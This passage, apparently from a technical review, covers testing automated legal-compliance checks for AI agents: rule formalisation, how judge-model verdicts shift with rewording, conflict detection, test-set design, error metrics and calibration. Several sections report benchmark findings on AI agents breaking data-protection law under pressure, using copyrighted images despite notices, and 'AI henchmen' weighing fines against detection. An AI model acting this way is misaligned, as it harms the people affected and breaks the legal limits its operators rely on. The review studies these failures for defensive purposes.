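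The nine trees per provision made 360 pairs, of which 304 had enough structure in common for a useful comparison. About half of those 304 pairs disagreed in at least one possible case. The number of disagreements was almost unrelated to how much the trees' concepts overlapped, measured as the share of the trees that the solver could compare (a rank correlation of 0.09). Two checklists can therefore look alike and still decide cases differently, so a company should test its checklists on cases as well as read them.

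Eight models split evenly over whether the AI Act's exception for law enforcement would let the police use a system that infers race from faces. Legal commentators also disagree about the exception. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while the organisation AlgorithmWatch argues for a narrower reading.

Another disagreement came from a plain mistake by the model Kimi K2.5. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms puts the burden of proof on a supplier who claims that a term was individually negotiated. The model turned this rule into an additional condition for treating the term as unfair. The method can't detect an error that both trees contain, and when the trees differ, a lawyer has to determine whether the cause is a mistake or a controversy.

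Vernie and Grabmair could not measure whether Claude had aligned the trees correctly. They explain that no benchmark exists for aligning formalizations of law, and that building one would require resolving the ambiguity they were studying, since two legal experts would probably disagree too. They chose Claude because it gave the most consistent results over five runs, but it could have made the same error each time.

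An answer key for exact, partial and conflicting matches would have the same problem wherever a provision's meaning is unsettled. In the C-Trace study, for example, a second judge's labels matched the reference procedure's in only 71% of consent violations. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) avoids this by testing models on gaps in contracts, where lawyers agree that the goal is to find the term the parties would have written. Statutes rarely have such an agreed test.

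The models in Vernie and Grabmair's study received only the text of each provision, without recitals, official guidelines or judgments. A lawyer would consult all of these, so the study probably overstates how far well-informed readings would diverge. A checker can reduce the divergence by supplying this material to the model. *Prompting Beats Fine-Tuning* addresses part of this task, ranking sentences by how well they explain a statutory term. Such a search could give the judge model the broad meaning of "sale" from *Inteligo Media*.

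### Does a model's answer survive rewording?

If a judge model's interpretation changes with the phrasing of the question, its answer depends partly on who wrote the prompt. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models for this problem on 138 insurance disputes, each of which depended on the ordinary meaning of a word such as "accessory". They asked about each dispute in nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or asking whether the person was *not* covered.

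Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment across all nine wordings of the question. GPT-4, the strongest model, still gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 disputes. Some wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, are also hard for people.

The researchers compared the models' answers with about 30 human answers per dispute. GPT-4 matched the human majority in 83% of disputes, but only after the researchers used the human answers to set its cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. All of these models are old, and most had little training beyond the basic stages.

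In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested leading models of the time on 500 hard questions from real cases, repeating each question word for word. The models' answers about which party should win sometimes changed between repetitions, even on settings meant to keep their output constant.

Newer evidence comes from outside the law. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 rules for how a helper should behave in a support conversation. They put each rule in several forms, including two that mean the same thing:

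- A condition: if the client has not asked for advice, the helper must do X.
- An exception: the helper must do X, but this does not apply if the client has asked for advice.

Six low-cost models gave different verdicts on equivalent forms of the same rule in 11% to 15% of cases. On deliberately difficult test cases with the rules in English, the rate ranged from 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 10.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict in at most 2.2% of cases. One model correctly noted that a counsellor had summarised the conversation, but still found a violation of a rule requiring a summary, because the rule was phrased as a double negative.

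This suggests a test that doesn't require knowing the correct labels. A company can write Articles 13(1) and 13(2) once as a ban with an exception and once as a single conditional rule, then compare the labels each version produces. If the labels differ, at least one is wrong. The study's exact rates are less certain because a language model drafted all the rules and nobody reviewed them before the experiment, so some pairs may not have been equivalent.

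Han and Kim also found that models differ in how literally they interpret facts. When a client only hinted at the situation the exception covers, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading, depending on the model. A shop would have the same problem if Anna replied "I get far too many of these", which hints at an objection to marketing but doesn't state one.

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) reports the most favourable results. The study compared models with people on four simple rules, including Hart's park rule, and varied separately whether a case broke the letter of the rule and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. One rule bans dogs from a restaurant to prevent noise. A well-behaved guide dog breaks the letter of the rule but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the reverse.

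The ratings of four newer small models depended on a rule's wording and purpose in much the same way as people's ratings did. Across different instructions and a reversed answer scale, the correlation between a model's average ratings and people's had a median of 0.91 and never fell below 0.77. In an earlier experiment, models' answers also tracked human judgments on scenarios written after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers can't explain the match.

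A compliance check can't rely on that figure directly, because it averages many runs and hides how much single answers vary, while a checker usually queries the model only once. Half of the cases were also easy because the letter and purpose of the rule agreed. The models' answers also varied less than people's, so a model can answer consistently even where human readers disagree.

Together, these experiments suggest that current models usually identify the purpose of a simple rule, but that a single verdict can depend on phrasing. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models are less sensitive to phrasing than small ones but still give some implausible answers. Unstable verdicts are also a poor sign of legal ambiguity. Han and Kim's models changed their verdicts on pairs of rules with the same meaning, and a model can give the same answer every time to a question on which lawyers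 disagree.

### Which provision prevails?

Sometimes each provision is clear, but the two point in different directions. Corazza and Palmirani, in *Technical report of the ERC project HyperModeLex*, list the three traditional preferences for such cases:

- The higher law prevails over the lower, for example a constitution over a statute.
- The more specific law prevails over the more general.
- The later law prevails over the earlier.

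A program can apply the preferences for higher-ranking and later provisions by using the rank and date stored with each provision. To apply the preference for the more specific provision, it must compare what the provisions cover. Provision A is more specific than provision B if B covers every case that A covers and also covers other cases. For example, Article 13(2) is more specific than Article 13(1) because it covers only marketing emails to existing customers, while Article 13(1) covers marketing emails in general. Many pairs of provisions only overlap, and then this preference does not settle which one prevails. A rule on email marketing and a rule on advertising to children both cover a marketing email to a child, but each also covers cases that the other does not.

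The preferences can also conflict, as they did over the email exception and Article 6 of the GDPR. A program that always chose the later law would apply the GDPR, which dates from 2016, over the ePrivacy Directive, which dates from 2002. A program that always chose the higher-ranking law would also apply the GDPR, because the email exception applies to the shop through a national statute, and an EU regulation outranks a national statute. Only the preference for the more specific law favours the email exception. In *Inteligo Media*, the Court of Justice applied the more specific rule, relying on the GDPR's own provision about how the two laws relate, so both programs would have reached the wrong result.

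It was unclear whether the two provisions conflicted. The exception permits the email and Article 6 requires a legal ground for using the address, so a shop could satisfy both by also having a ground under Article 6. One data protection authority had required this, according to Chambers' *Relaxation of the rules on direct marketing*. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the judgment as contradicting the previous view that a legal basis under the GDPR was always necessary. A checker therefore has to interpret the law to determine whether one provision replaces the other or both apply together, before it determines which prevails.

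ICTRecht's *Inteligo Media* notes that it is uncertain whether the Court's reasoning extends to cookies. The corpus should therefore record the directive's priority over the GDPR as a link between these particular provisions, not as a general rule.

### Finding provisions that conflict

A company can search its corpus for conflicts so that a lawyer can resolve them before the agent runs into them. *Clash-of-Leges* (Italiani, Moro and Ragazzi, 2025) presents the main test of this on real legislation, built from rulings of Italy's Constitutional Court. It contains 632 conflicting pairs of articles. The pairs without a conflict come from cases where someone alleged one and the Court disagreed, so they are harder to classify than random pairs.

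| Model | Flagged pairs that conflict | Conflicts found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the task | 83.9% | 65.0% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the task | 85.7% | 52.5% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 89.2% | 41.2% | 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no extra training | 93.8% | 37.5% | 53.6% |

On the Italian texts, the models were usually right when they flagged a conflict, but they missed between a third and almost two thirds of the conflicts. On an English translation, the best model found 73.8% of them.

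The F1 scores are worse than they look, because a program that labelled every pair a conflict would have an F1 of about 77%, higher than any model in the table. That figure is based on the published percentages, which imply that 80 of the 127 test pairs were conflicts. The models are old, and newer ones may do better. The task also differs from the shop's, because many of these conflicts concern whether a regional law is valid under a national law or the constitution. The reason for the conflict often isn't clear from the wording of the two articles.

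Scale is also a problem in a real corpus, because nobody knows which pairs of clauses to compare. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) searched workplace policies for contradictions. A local government's 1,755 clauses form about 1.5 million pairs. The paper counts two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and no single course of action can satisfy both.

Because embedding search matches clauses by topic, their system has a language model invent a clause that would contradict the original, and then looks for real clauses close to either one:

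score(x) = 0.5 × cos(c, x) + 0.5 × cos(h, x)

Here c, h and x are the embeddings of the original clause, the invented clause and a candidate. For example, if the original clause says employees may not schedule leave in their final two weeks, the invented clause says they may. In the local government's policies, this method placed a correct clause in the top 20 results for 88% of planted contradictions, up from 81%.

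A judge model then checked each remaining pair. GPT-5.1 raised 29 false alarms when it received only the two clauses, but 5 when it also received the five clauses before and after each one, because the surrounding text often contained an exception that removed the conflict. With this added text, it also found fewer of the 100 contradictions, 76 instead of 81. The models found 55% to 59% of contradictions between documents, compared with 82% to 94% of those within one document.

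The researchers wrote most of these contradictions themselves, which may make them easier to find than real ones. But the system also found five real contradictions in the rules of a university and a US federal agency. For instance, two university policies required different forms for the same discrimination report.

*Policy Central* (2026), which studies police policies, points out that similarity search can still miss a pair of conflicting rules because the two need not resemble each other. For one kind of check, its system skips that search and has a cheap model screen every section before a more expensive one confirms the result. Formal logic can also expose conflicts. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o found an inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three strategies, while a version of the rules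 in the logic language Prolog exposed it every time. The Prolog version is reliable only if someone has encoded the right reading of the rules.

### What to do with an unsettled question

Suppose the old checkout page did let customers refuse, so the only remaining question is whether cheese is similar to wine. The shop has four options.

| Option | What happens to the email | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
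| Choose one reading | The program sends or blocks it under a fixed rule. | A wrong choice affects every similar email. |
| Adopt the strictest reading | The program blocks it. | The shop loses lawful emails. |
| Record all readings | The program notes that it is lawful on one reading and unlawful on the other. | Somebody still has to decide. |
| Escalate | The program holds it for a person. | Review takes time, and the birthday may pass. |

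Choosing one reading is quick and treats customers alike. It is reasonable if a lawyer makes the choice and writes down the reasons, but risky if a judge model makes it unnoticed, because the record then contains a confident label and no sign of the alternative. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in court cases, where a model's answer can sideline the rival readings the parties are arguing about.

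The strictest reading protects best against missed conflicts, but it can create unnecessary work. The authority that required a legal ground under Article 6 for emails to existing customers made companies carry out a time-consuming assessment that, on the Court's later reading, the law did not require. When two duties conflict, there may be no strictest reading. If Anna asks the shop to delete her data and never email her again, a shop that reads the first request strictly would delete her address everywhere, including from the opt-out list it needs to honour the second.

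Recording all readings preserves the most information and shows when a doubt makes no difference. If every reading gives the same result, the program can act on that result. But n independent doubts with two readings each produce 2ⁿ combinations, or 1,024 for ten doubts. Several models can propose the readings, as in Vernie and Grabmair's method, but a lawyer has to remove the mistakes and add any reading that all the models missed.

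Escalation gives the decision to someone who can take responsibility for it, but it takes reviewers' time. When the meaning of a provision is unsettled, the program should escalate the question rather than each email. A lawyer can decide once whether this shop's cheese counts as similar to its wine, and the program can apply the answer to the whole campaign. Until the lawyer decides, blocking is the safer default for a discount email, since a lost sale costs little. The record of the decision should include its date and a link to the provision it interprets, so that the shop can find and reconsider it when a court rules on the point.

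## Measuring how often the check is wrong

A company measures how often its check is wrong by running the check on actions whose correct labels it already knows. The measured error rate depends on which actions the company picks and who decides the correct labels.

### Building the test set

Each test item should contain the tool call, the company's records and the date, as the check would have them in use. It should also list the provisions that bear on the action, with the correct label for each provision and whether each of its elements is met, not met or open. If the test set records only a final "allow" or "block", nobody can tell whether a mistake came from the description, the search or the judge model.

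Actions from the agent's logs show what the check will normally face, but few of them will be unlawful. The company therefore has to invent violations, and these tend to be too easy to spot. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *AIReg-Bench*, which tests whether language models can judge compliance with the EU AI Act from technical documentation for fictional AI systems. Short prompts produced obvious and superficial violations, so they had gpt-4.1-mini work in three stages: invent a system, plan whether and how it would break one article, and write a passage to fit the plan. Legal experts gave the 120 resulting passages a median score of 4 out of 5 for plausibility.

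A test set also needs near-misses, lawful actions that closely resemble unlawful ones. Without them, a checker that flagged every marketing email would look excellent. The simplest way to make near-misses is to change one or two facts at a time. In the versions below, Anna never consented, and any fact not mentioned meets the requirements of Article 13(2) of the ePrivacy Directive.

| Version of the email | Correct label for Article 13(1) |
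|---|---|
| Every condition of the exception holds | Does not apply |
| The message has no way to refuse | Conflicting |
| The shop bought the address from another company | Conflicting |
| The shop bought the address, but it belongs to a company | Does not apply |
| The record of the old checkout page is lost | Partial |

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) applies the same idea to photographs. It pairs 100 public-domain pictures from the US National Park Service with 100 copyrighted ones from a stock library, keeping only pairs with similar content and quality. An agent can tell which pictures it may use only from the copyright notice in the file's data.

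How much an accuracy score means also depends on the mix of labels in the test set. The GDPR test set used by Li and colleagues consists mostly of prohibited cases, so a model that always answered "prohibited" would be right 76% of the time. Their AI Act set has 202 permitted cases, 187 prohibited ones and 211 where the Act doesn't apply, so giving the same answer every time would score at most 35%.

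A small test set proves little, even if the check makes no mistakes on it. If a check gets all n items right, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) is

n / (n + 3.84).

A check that gets 15 out of 15 answers right could still have a true accuracy as low as 80%. Showing that a check catches at least 95% of conflicts takes 73 conflicts without a miss, and showing 99% takes about 380.

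These figures are valid only if the items are independent, and near-copies are not. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 600 requests to agents, made up of 60 originals and nine variations of each written by a language model. If all 600 were independent, the share of lawful trials for one model, Qwen3 8B, would lie between 49.5% and 55.9%. Allowing for the near-copies widens the range to between 44.5% and 60.8%. Likewise, ten versions of a shop's birthday email should count as much less than ten items.

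### When lawyers disagree

Several lawyers should label each item without seeing one another's answers or the checker's. Marino and colleagues used six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, and had three of them score each passage from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.651, which the researchers consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two people, one who tended to score low and one who tended to score high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept their scores to avoid excluding anyone after seeing the results.

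The experts disagreed most about a credit scoring system, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so anyone using only the median would treat the system as very probably compliant, although one of the three experts thought the opposite. A test set for a compliance check should therefore keep all three answers. If lawyers still disagree about an element after checking for slips, the element is disputed and the correct label is "partial". A checker that labels it "exact" is wrong, even if most of the lawyers would agree with that label.

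The experts could also mark a passage as difficult, but they rarely did, so their disagreement is a better sign of difficulty than these marks.

Ten language models from 2024 and 2025 then scored the same passages. Their agreement with the median expert, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. o3-mini gave a higher compliance score than the median expert for 54.2% of the passages and a lower one for only 1.7%, and a judge model that lenient would miss conflicts. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but worsened its scores on the other three measures.

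### Counting the mistakes

A confusion table counts how often the check gave each label to each kind of item. The invented example below covers 1,000 emails and one provision, Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, which requires a company to use only the personal data it needs.

| Correct label | Check answers "exact" | Check answers "partial" | Check answers "conflicting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (700) | 640, right | 50, needless review | 10, lawful email blocked |
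| Partial (200) | 40, open question ignored | 150, right | 10, email blocked too early |
| Conflicting (100) | 8, unlawful email sent | 12, held for review | 80, right |

Three measures summarise the table:

- Precision is the share of "conflicting" labels that are right: 80 / (10 + 10 + 80) = 80%.
- Recall is the share of conflicts that the check labels "conflicting": 80 / 100 = 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of lawful emails that the check blocks or holds: (50 + 10) / 700 = 8.6%.

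If the program holds every partial match for a person to review, it also stops the 12 conflicts labelled "partial", which brings the share of conflicts stopped to 92%. A company that publishes a recall figure should therefore state whether it counts partial matches as caught.

The most serious mistakes are in the first column, where eight unlawful emails go out and nobody can recall them. The 40 emails with an ignored open question can do more damage than those eight. If a quarter of them proved unlawful once somebody looked up the missing fact, that would add ten unlawful emails. When the check blocks a lawful birthday email, the shop loses perhaps one sale. A needless review takes a few minutes.

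The most serious mistake depends on whether the provision bans or permits an action. A ban such as Article 13(1) is never labelled "exact", so the most serious mistake is to label a conflict "does not apply". For a permission such as Article 13(2), it is to label the provision "exact" when a condition has failed or is still unresolved, because that lifts the ban.

Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The check in the table is right 87% of the time, but a program that labelled every email "exact" would be right 70% of the time without catching anything.

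Precision also depends on how common violations are. Suppose a check catches 90% of unlawful emails and flags 1% of lawful ones. On a test set with 500 of each, it raises 450 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so its precision is 99%. In a shop where only 10 in 1,000 emails are unlawful, the same check raises 9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so its precision is only 48%. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on this mix, so they carry over better from a test set to real use if the test emails are about as hard as real ones.

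### How errors multiply

Suppose that extraction, which turns the tool call into a description, works for 90% of the unlawful actions, and that retrieval and judgment each work 90% of the time as well. If the failures are independent, the check catches

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729,

or about 73% of conflicts. Independence means that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. In practice, an unusual email may confuse all three steps at once. If all the failures fell on the same actions, the check would catch 90% of conflicts, and if no two failures ever fell on the same action, it would catch 70%. The independent estimate is thus a reasonable guide, and closer to the pessimistic end.

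False alarms add up over a whole task. Suppose a lawful task takes 20 actions and the program checks each one against ten provisions, which makes 200 checks. If each check has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

About 63% of lawful tasks would stop at least once, even though each check is right 99.5% of the time. For only 5% to stop, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 3,900 checks.

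The assumption of independence matters far more in this calculation. A judge model that misreads a provision is likely to misread it for every action in the task. If each of the ten provisions were misread either for all 20 actions or for none, only about 5% of tasks would stop (1 − 0.995¹⁰), but each of those tasks would produce 20 false alarms. A company should therefore count stopped tasks directly instead of calculating them from the error rate of a single check.

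### Tests of agents under real law

Several published tests give an agent a job that real law regulates and count how often it breaks the law. This measures the agent's conduct, not how accurately a matcher labels its proposed actions, since an agent that often breaks the law may be easy or hard to catch. For a matcher, these tests are mainly a source of labelled actions, so their value depends on how well the labels were validated.

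#### A fixed list of unlawful arguments

The 600 requests of Lichkovski and colleagues cover six areas of EU law, including copyright, competition and data protection. In the data protection part, an agent handles accident claims for a car insurer, using tools that let it choose, for example, whether to detect faces or voices in dashcam footage. The researchers listed the tool-call arguments that would be unlawful for each request, and a program compared the agent's first tool calls with the list. Seven models from 2025 avoided every listed argument in 38% (Qwen3 14B) to 55% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of trials.

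These rates exclude trials in which the agent never called the tool the request required, which left only about 30% of trials in the worst area. The agent's instructions in the data protection part also told it to be "as comprehensive as you can" and not to ask for permission, which probably made it switch on more options than necessary.

A fixed list always gives the same verdict on the same call, but that verdict can be legally wrong. The paper describes no review of the lists by outside lawyers. One request is for a summary of a video with the relevant audio events, and the list treats voice detection as a breach of Article 6 of the GDPR. The researchers acknowledge that their lists leave out other legal grounds, such as a contract or a legitimate interest. As long as one of these grounds might apply, the correct label is "partial", but a matcher that gave this label would lose marks on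 the benchmark.

The researchers also added the text of the relevant laws to Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions, but this barely changed its behavior. For the insurer, the text included Article 9(1) of the GDPR, which bans processing sensitive data, but not the exceptions in Article 9(2).

#### AI judges and human reviewers

In May 2026, the research foundation Aithos introduced LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents), a set of ten scenarios, each built around one provision of the GDPR or the AI Act. In each scenario, an agent receives instructions it can't carry out without breaking the provision. A second model plays the user, simulates the tools' replies and steers the agent towards the violation. In one scenario, the agent has instructions to sell upgrades to everyone, and a confused elderly customer asks it about a routine device notification.

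Twelve leading models complied with the law in 7% to 54% of runs. Aithos warns that these rates can be used to compare how well models resist pressure, but not to predict how often agents break the law in ordinary use.

Three judge models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, checked each conversation against the text of the law to determine whether the agent had complied. Human experts, including lawyers, then reviewed the verdicts and overruled some. Across more than 3,000 runs, the models' verdicts matched the experts' 96.7% of the time.

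This is the most thorough validation of the three conduct tests, and it suggests that strong models can recognise a violation in a full transcript. But the figure probably overstates how accurate a matcher would be. The reviewers corrected existing verdicts instead of writing their own first, which makes agreement more likely. Violations were also so common that a judge could score well by expecting one. In a later baseline, agents complied in 31% of runs on average, so a judge that always answered "violation" would have been right about 69% of the time. Every scenario also requires a breach to complete the job, so an agent can stay within the law only by refusing or holding back. The test includes no lawful versions of these jobs, so it can't measure how often the judges would wrongly flag them.

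One of the ten verdicts also raises a legal question. In that test, a team leader asks for an overview of employees' engagement based on workplace communications. Every model complied, and Aithos counted every run as a breach of Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, which bans AI systems that infer emotions at work. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude inferring emotions from written text.

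If the communications were written messages, the correct label might therefore be "does not apply", but this isn't certain. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reports that the guidelines' example is about judging the style or tone of an article, which is very different from monitoring staff. The European Commission also describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves the authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice. A test set should record several lawyers' answers for items like this. A judge model can also get such an item wrong even when it is given the right article, because the limit to biometric data comes from a definition elsewhere in the Act.

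A follow-up to the LARA study, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), gave the agents the jurisdiction, the text of the law, an instruction to follow it and examples of the breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%. A compliance lawyer helped check the verdicts on compliance. One reader objected that the agents were still instructed to do something illegal, so the study shows how they handle contradictory orders, not that they break the law unprompted. That is a fair limit on the result, but companies do give contradictory orders, and the result supports putting a check outside the agent, although it doesn't show how well such a check would work.

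#### Answers known from the source

Hui and colleagues avoided disputes about labels by designing each item so that the correct label was known in advance. An agent had to choose a picture from their 200 photographs for a website, a T-shirt or a pitch deck. Choosing a stock photograph counted as a violation, because the agent had no sign of a licence and the researchers had excluded situations where the copying might be fair use under US law.

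| Instruction | People | Commercial models | Models with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of copyright | 33–40% | 38–44% | 45–50% |
| Respect copyright | 0–7% | 10–18% | 18–25% |
| Hurry, and don't worry about licences | 46–50% | 20–38% | 52–67% |

The figures show the share of tasks with a violation, for 176 people without legal training and 11 models. Since half of the photographs were copyrighted, picking one at random would break the rule about half the time. When copyright was not mentioned, the weaker models did no better than that.

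The reasons for the violations are more useful than the rates for building a matcher. The researchers examined 100 violations. In about 45, the agent never opened the file's data, which contained the copyright notice. In about 25, it read the notice and used the picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed that the user had already secured the rights. A check could prevent the first kind by having code read the notice before every use of a picture, as part of describing the action.

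The benchmark is less suitable for testing the label "partial". In one version, the researchers removed the copyright notices, and many models then broke the rule more often. An agent could no longer tell the pictures apart reliably, so a matcher should answer that the copyright status is unknown. But the benchmark still counts each picture as either lawful or unlawful.

### A compliance agent for Canadian and Quebec law

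*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a system that judges texts instead of agents' actions. A language model scores each text from 0 (a grave violation) to 1 (full compliance). The system flags texts that score 0.80 or less and texts for which the model returns no usable score. The legal corpus has 13 Canadian, Quebec, municipal and international instruments, including Quebec's privacy law and the Paris Agreement.

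The test, published in October 2026, had 15 short statements by invented governments. The scores separated the two groups completely:

| Texts | Number | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming | 5 | 0.90–0.98 |
| One violation | 5 | 0.00–0.05 |
| Several violations | 5 | 0.00–0.05 |

The scores also changed little when the researchers submitted three of the texts five times each. The conforming text scored between 0.88 and 0.95, and the other two scored between 0 and 0.05. The average standard deviation was 0.03.

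These results are weak evidence for a real check, as Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault explain. With 15 texts, the true accuracy could be as low as 80%. The evidence on false alarms is even weaker, because only five texts were conforming and the true share of such texts that pass could be as low as 57%. The violations are also obvious. One statement announces a total embargo on medicines, including essential ones for civilians, which a language model can classify as unlawful without reading any statute. No text was borderline, and no score fell between 0.05 and 0.88, so the test doesn't measure how the check handles partial matches. The two researchers labelled the texts themselves, without an independent annotator.

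The test also involves less matching than the description of the system suggests. When the agent starts, it retrieves the three passages closest to the question "what are the key points of this document?" and summarises them. The model receives this same summary with every text it scores. The agent never searches for the provisions that bear on a particular text, so the perfect result measures what the model learned about law in training, perhaps with some help from the summary. A separate test of the search also had a perfect score, but it counted any passage containing a listed keyword as relevant, and the lists included words as general as "law" or "protection".

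### Does any test cover the whole chain?

| Test | What it labels | Who set the correct answer | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichkovski and colleagues | An agent's first tool calls | The researchers, in a fixed list | Seven from 2025, including three small ones |
| Aithos | A whole conversation | Three judge models, then human experts | Twelve leading models of May 2026 |
| Hui and colleagues | The picture an agent chose | The picture's source | Eleven from May 2024 to December 2025 |
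| Marino and colleagues | A passage of documentation | Three legal experts per passage | Ten from 2024 and 2025 |
| Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault | A short statement | The two researchers | One with public weights, from 2025 |

Newer models have replaced most of those in the table. Several results on single steps of the check, including those for C-Trace, *Code-as-Auditor* and VFM-4B, also come from small or old models. Current models may do better, but the tests would need to be repeated to find out by how much.

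None of the tests in the table covers the whole check, from the tool call to the description, the search and a label for each provision. Two earlier studies come closer. The C-Trace experiments traced errors in the description through to missed violations but had no search step, and *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* matched only calls already known to be overreach.

A company can run such a test on its own agent. It would collect a few hundred logged and invented actions, have several lawyers label them, and run the check on each one twice. The first run starts from the raw tool call, as in real use. In the second, the judge model receives a human-corrected description and the right provisions. Mistakes that disappear in the second run come from the description or the search. The rest come from the judge model or the rules that combine its answers.

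## Setting thresholds and sending cases to people

The judge model often rates an email as only probably lawful or probably unlawful. The company has to decide how much doubt it will accept before the program blocks the email or holds it for a person. That depends on how much harm it would do to stop a lawful email or send an unlawful one.

### When blocking is cheaper

Let p be the probability that an email breaks the law, M the cost of missing a violation and F the cost of a false alarm. Allowing the email has an expected cost of p × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Blocking is cheaper when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

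p > F / (F + M).

Suppose wrongly blocking a birthday email costs the shop €4 in lost profit, and sending an unlawful one costs €96 on average in complaints, legal work and the risk of a fine. The program should then block an email if its chance of being unlawful is above 4 / (4 + 96) = 4%. At 10%, allowing the email costs €9.60 on average and blocking it costs €3.60, so the program should block it. At 2%, allowing it costs €1.92 and blocking it costs €3.92, so the program should allow it.

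M should include the harm to the recipient as well as the expected fine. If it covered only the fine, a shop that expected never to be caught might set M at €1, which would raise the threshold to 80% and let through emails that are probably unlawful. The "AI henchmen" in *Law-Following AI* reason this way. A lawyer should help set M for each provision.

A third option is to pay R for a person to review the email. If the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest option when

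R / M < p < 1 − R / F.

If a review costs €1 (R), the program should allow emails whose probability of a violation is below about 1%, hold those between 1% and 75% for review, and block the rest. If a review costs more than €3.84, it is never the cheapest option. To stay under that limit, a lawyer who charges €120 an hour would have to decide each email in less than two minutes.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

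The rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 4% of the emails it rates at 4% are unlawful, and likewise for other ratings. Suppose 5% of the emails it rates at 1% are unlawful. A program choosing between allowing and blocking would allow these emails at an expected cost of €4.80 each, although blocking them would cost €3.80 each.

Leading models can be badly calibrated on legal questions. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 estimate the probability that the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 200 cases. On average, their estimates differed from the actual share of violations by 16 and 21 percentage points. An error of that size would make a 4% threshold meaningless. Predicting a court's decision is probably harder than checking an email, but the shop would still have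 to measure its own model's error.

A common way to correct overconfidence is to convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divide by a constant fitted on labelled examples, and then convert the result back to a probability. With a constant of 2, 99% becomes 91%. The emails stay ranked in the same order, so the model doesn't get better at telling lawful emails from unlawful ones.

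Calibration also depends on how common violations are. In another of Saka's tests, a formula combined the models' scores with the 89.8% violation rate of the training cases, although only half of the test cases had a violation. The calibration error rose to about 46 points for both models. A shop could also get misleading probabilities by calibrating on a test set where half the emails are unlawful when the real share is 1 in 100. A rating of 90% on that test set means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by the real odds of 1 to 99 gives odds of about 0.091, or a probability of 8.3%.

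A similarity score is not a probability. A cosine of 0.93 between the birthday email and Article 13(1) doesn't mean a 93% chance of anything. A company can fit a curve that uses observed frequencies to convert scores into probabilities, but emails sent with and without consent have nearly the same score, so they get nearly the same probability. If 1 in 100 marketing emails is unlawful, every one of them might get about 1%, which would be well calibrated but useless for deciding which to block.

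### One similarity score, three bands

Atri (2026), in *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval*, checks compliance by using a small dual encoder to score how similar a contract clause is to a rule. Clauses that score below a lower cut-off count as non-compliant, those above an upper cut-off count as compliant, and a person reviews the ones in between.

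Atri chose the cut-offs by trying a grid of values on validation data, which are labelled examples set aside for tuning. It aimed to decide as many pairs as possible automatically while keeping errors among those decisions to 2% or less. Only about 0.6% of the pairs were positive. One version gave positive examples no extra weight in training, and the other weighted them heavily.

| Measure | No extra weight | Heavy weight |
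|---|---|---|
| Positives found, single cut-off | 20.0% | 97.5% |
| Positive answers that were right, single cut-off | 25.6% | 17.4% |
| Errors in testing, single cut-off | 0.90% | 3.02% |
| Pairs decided automatically, three bands | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| Errors among those in validation | 0.17% | 0% |
| Errors among those in testing | 1.15% | 3.18% |

An error rate of 1.15% is worse than that of a program that always answers "no", which would be wrong for only 0.6% of pairs and would meet the 2% limit without finding a single positive. Of 10,000 pairs, about 60 are positive. With a single cut-off, the version without extra weight finds 12 of them. The heavily weighted version finds about 58 but also flags about 278 pairs that are not positive. A company should therefore set a separate limit on the share of violations missed, since a limit on overall error hardly constrains the program when violations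 are rare.

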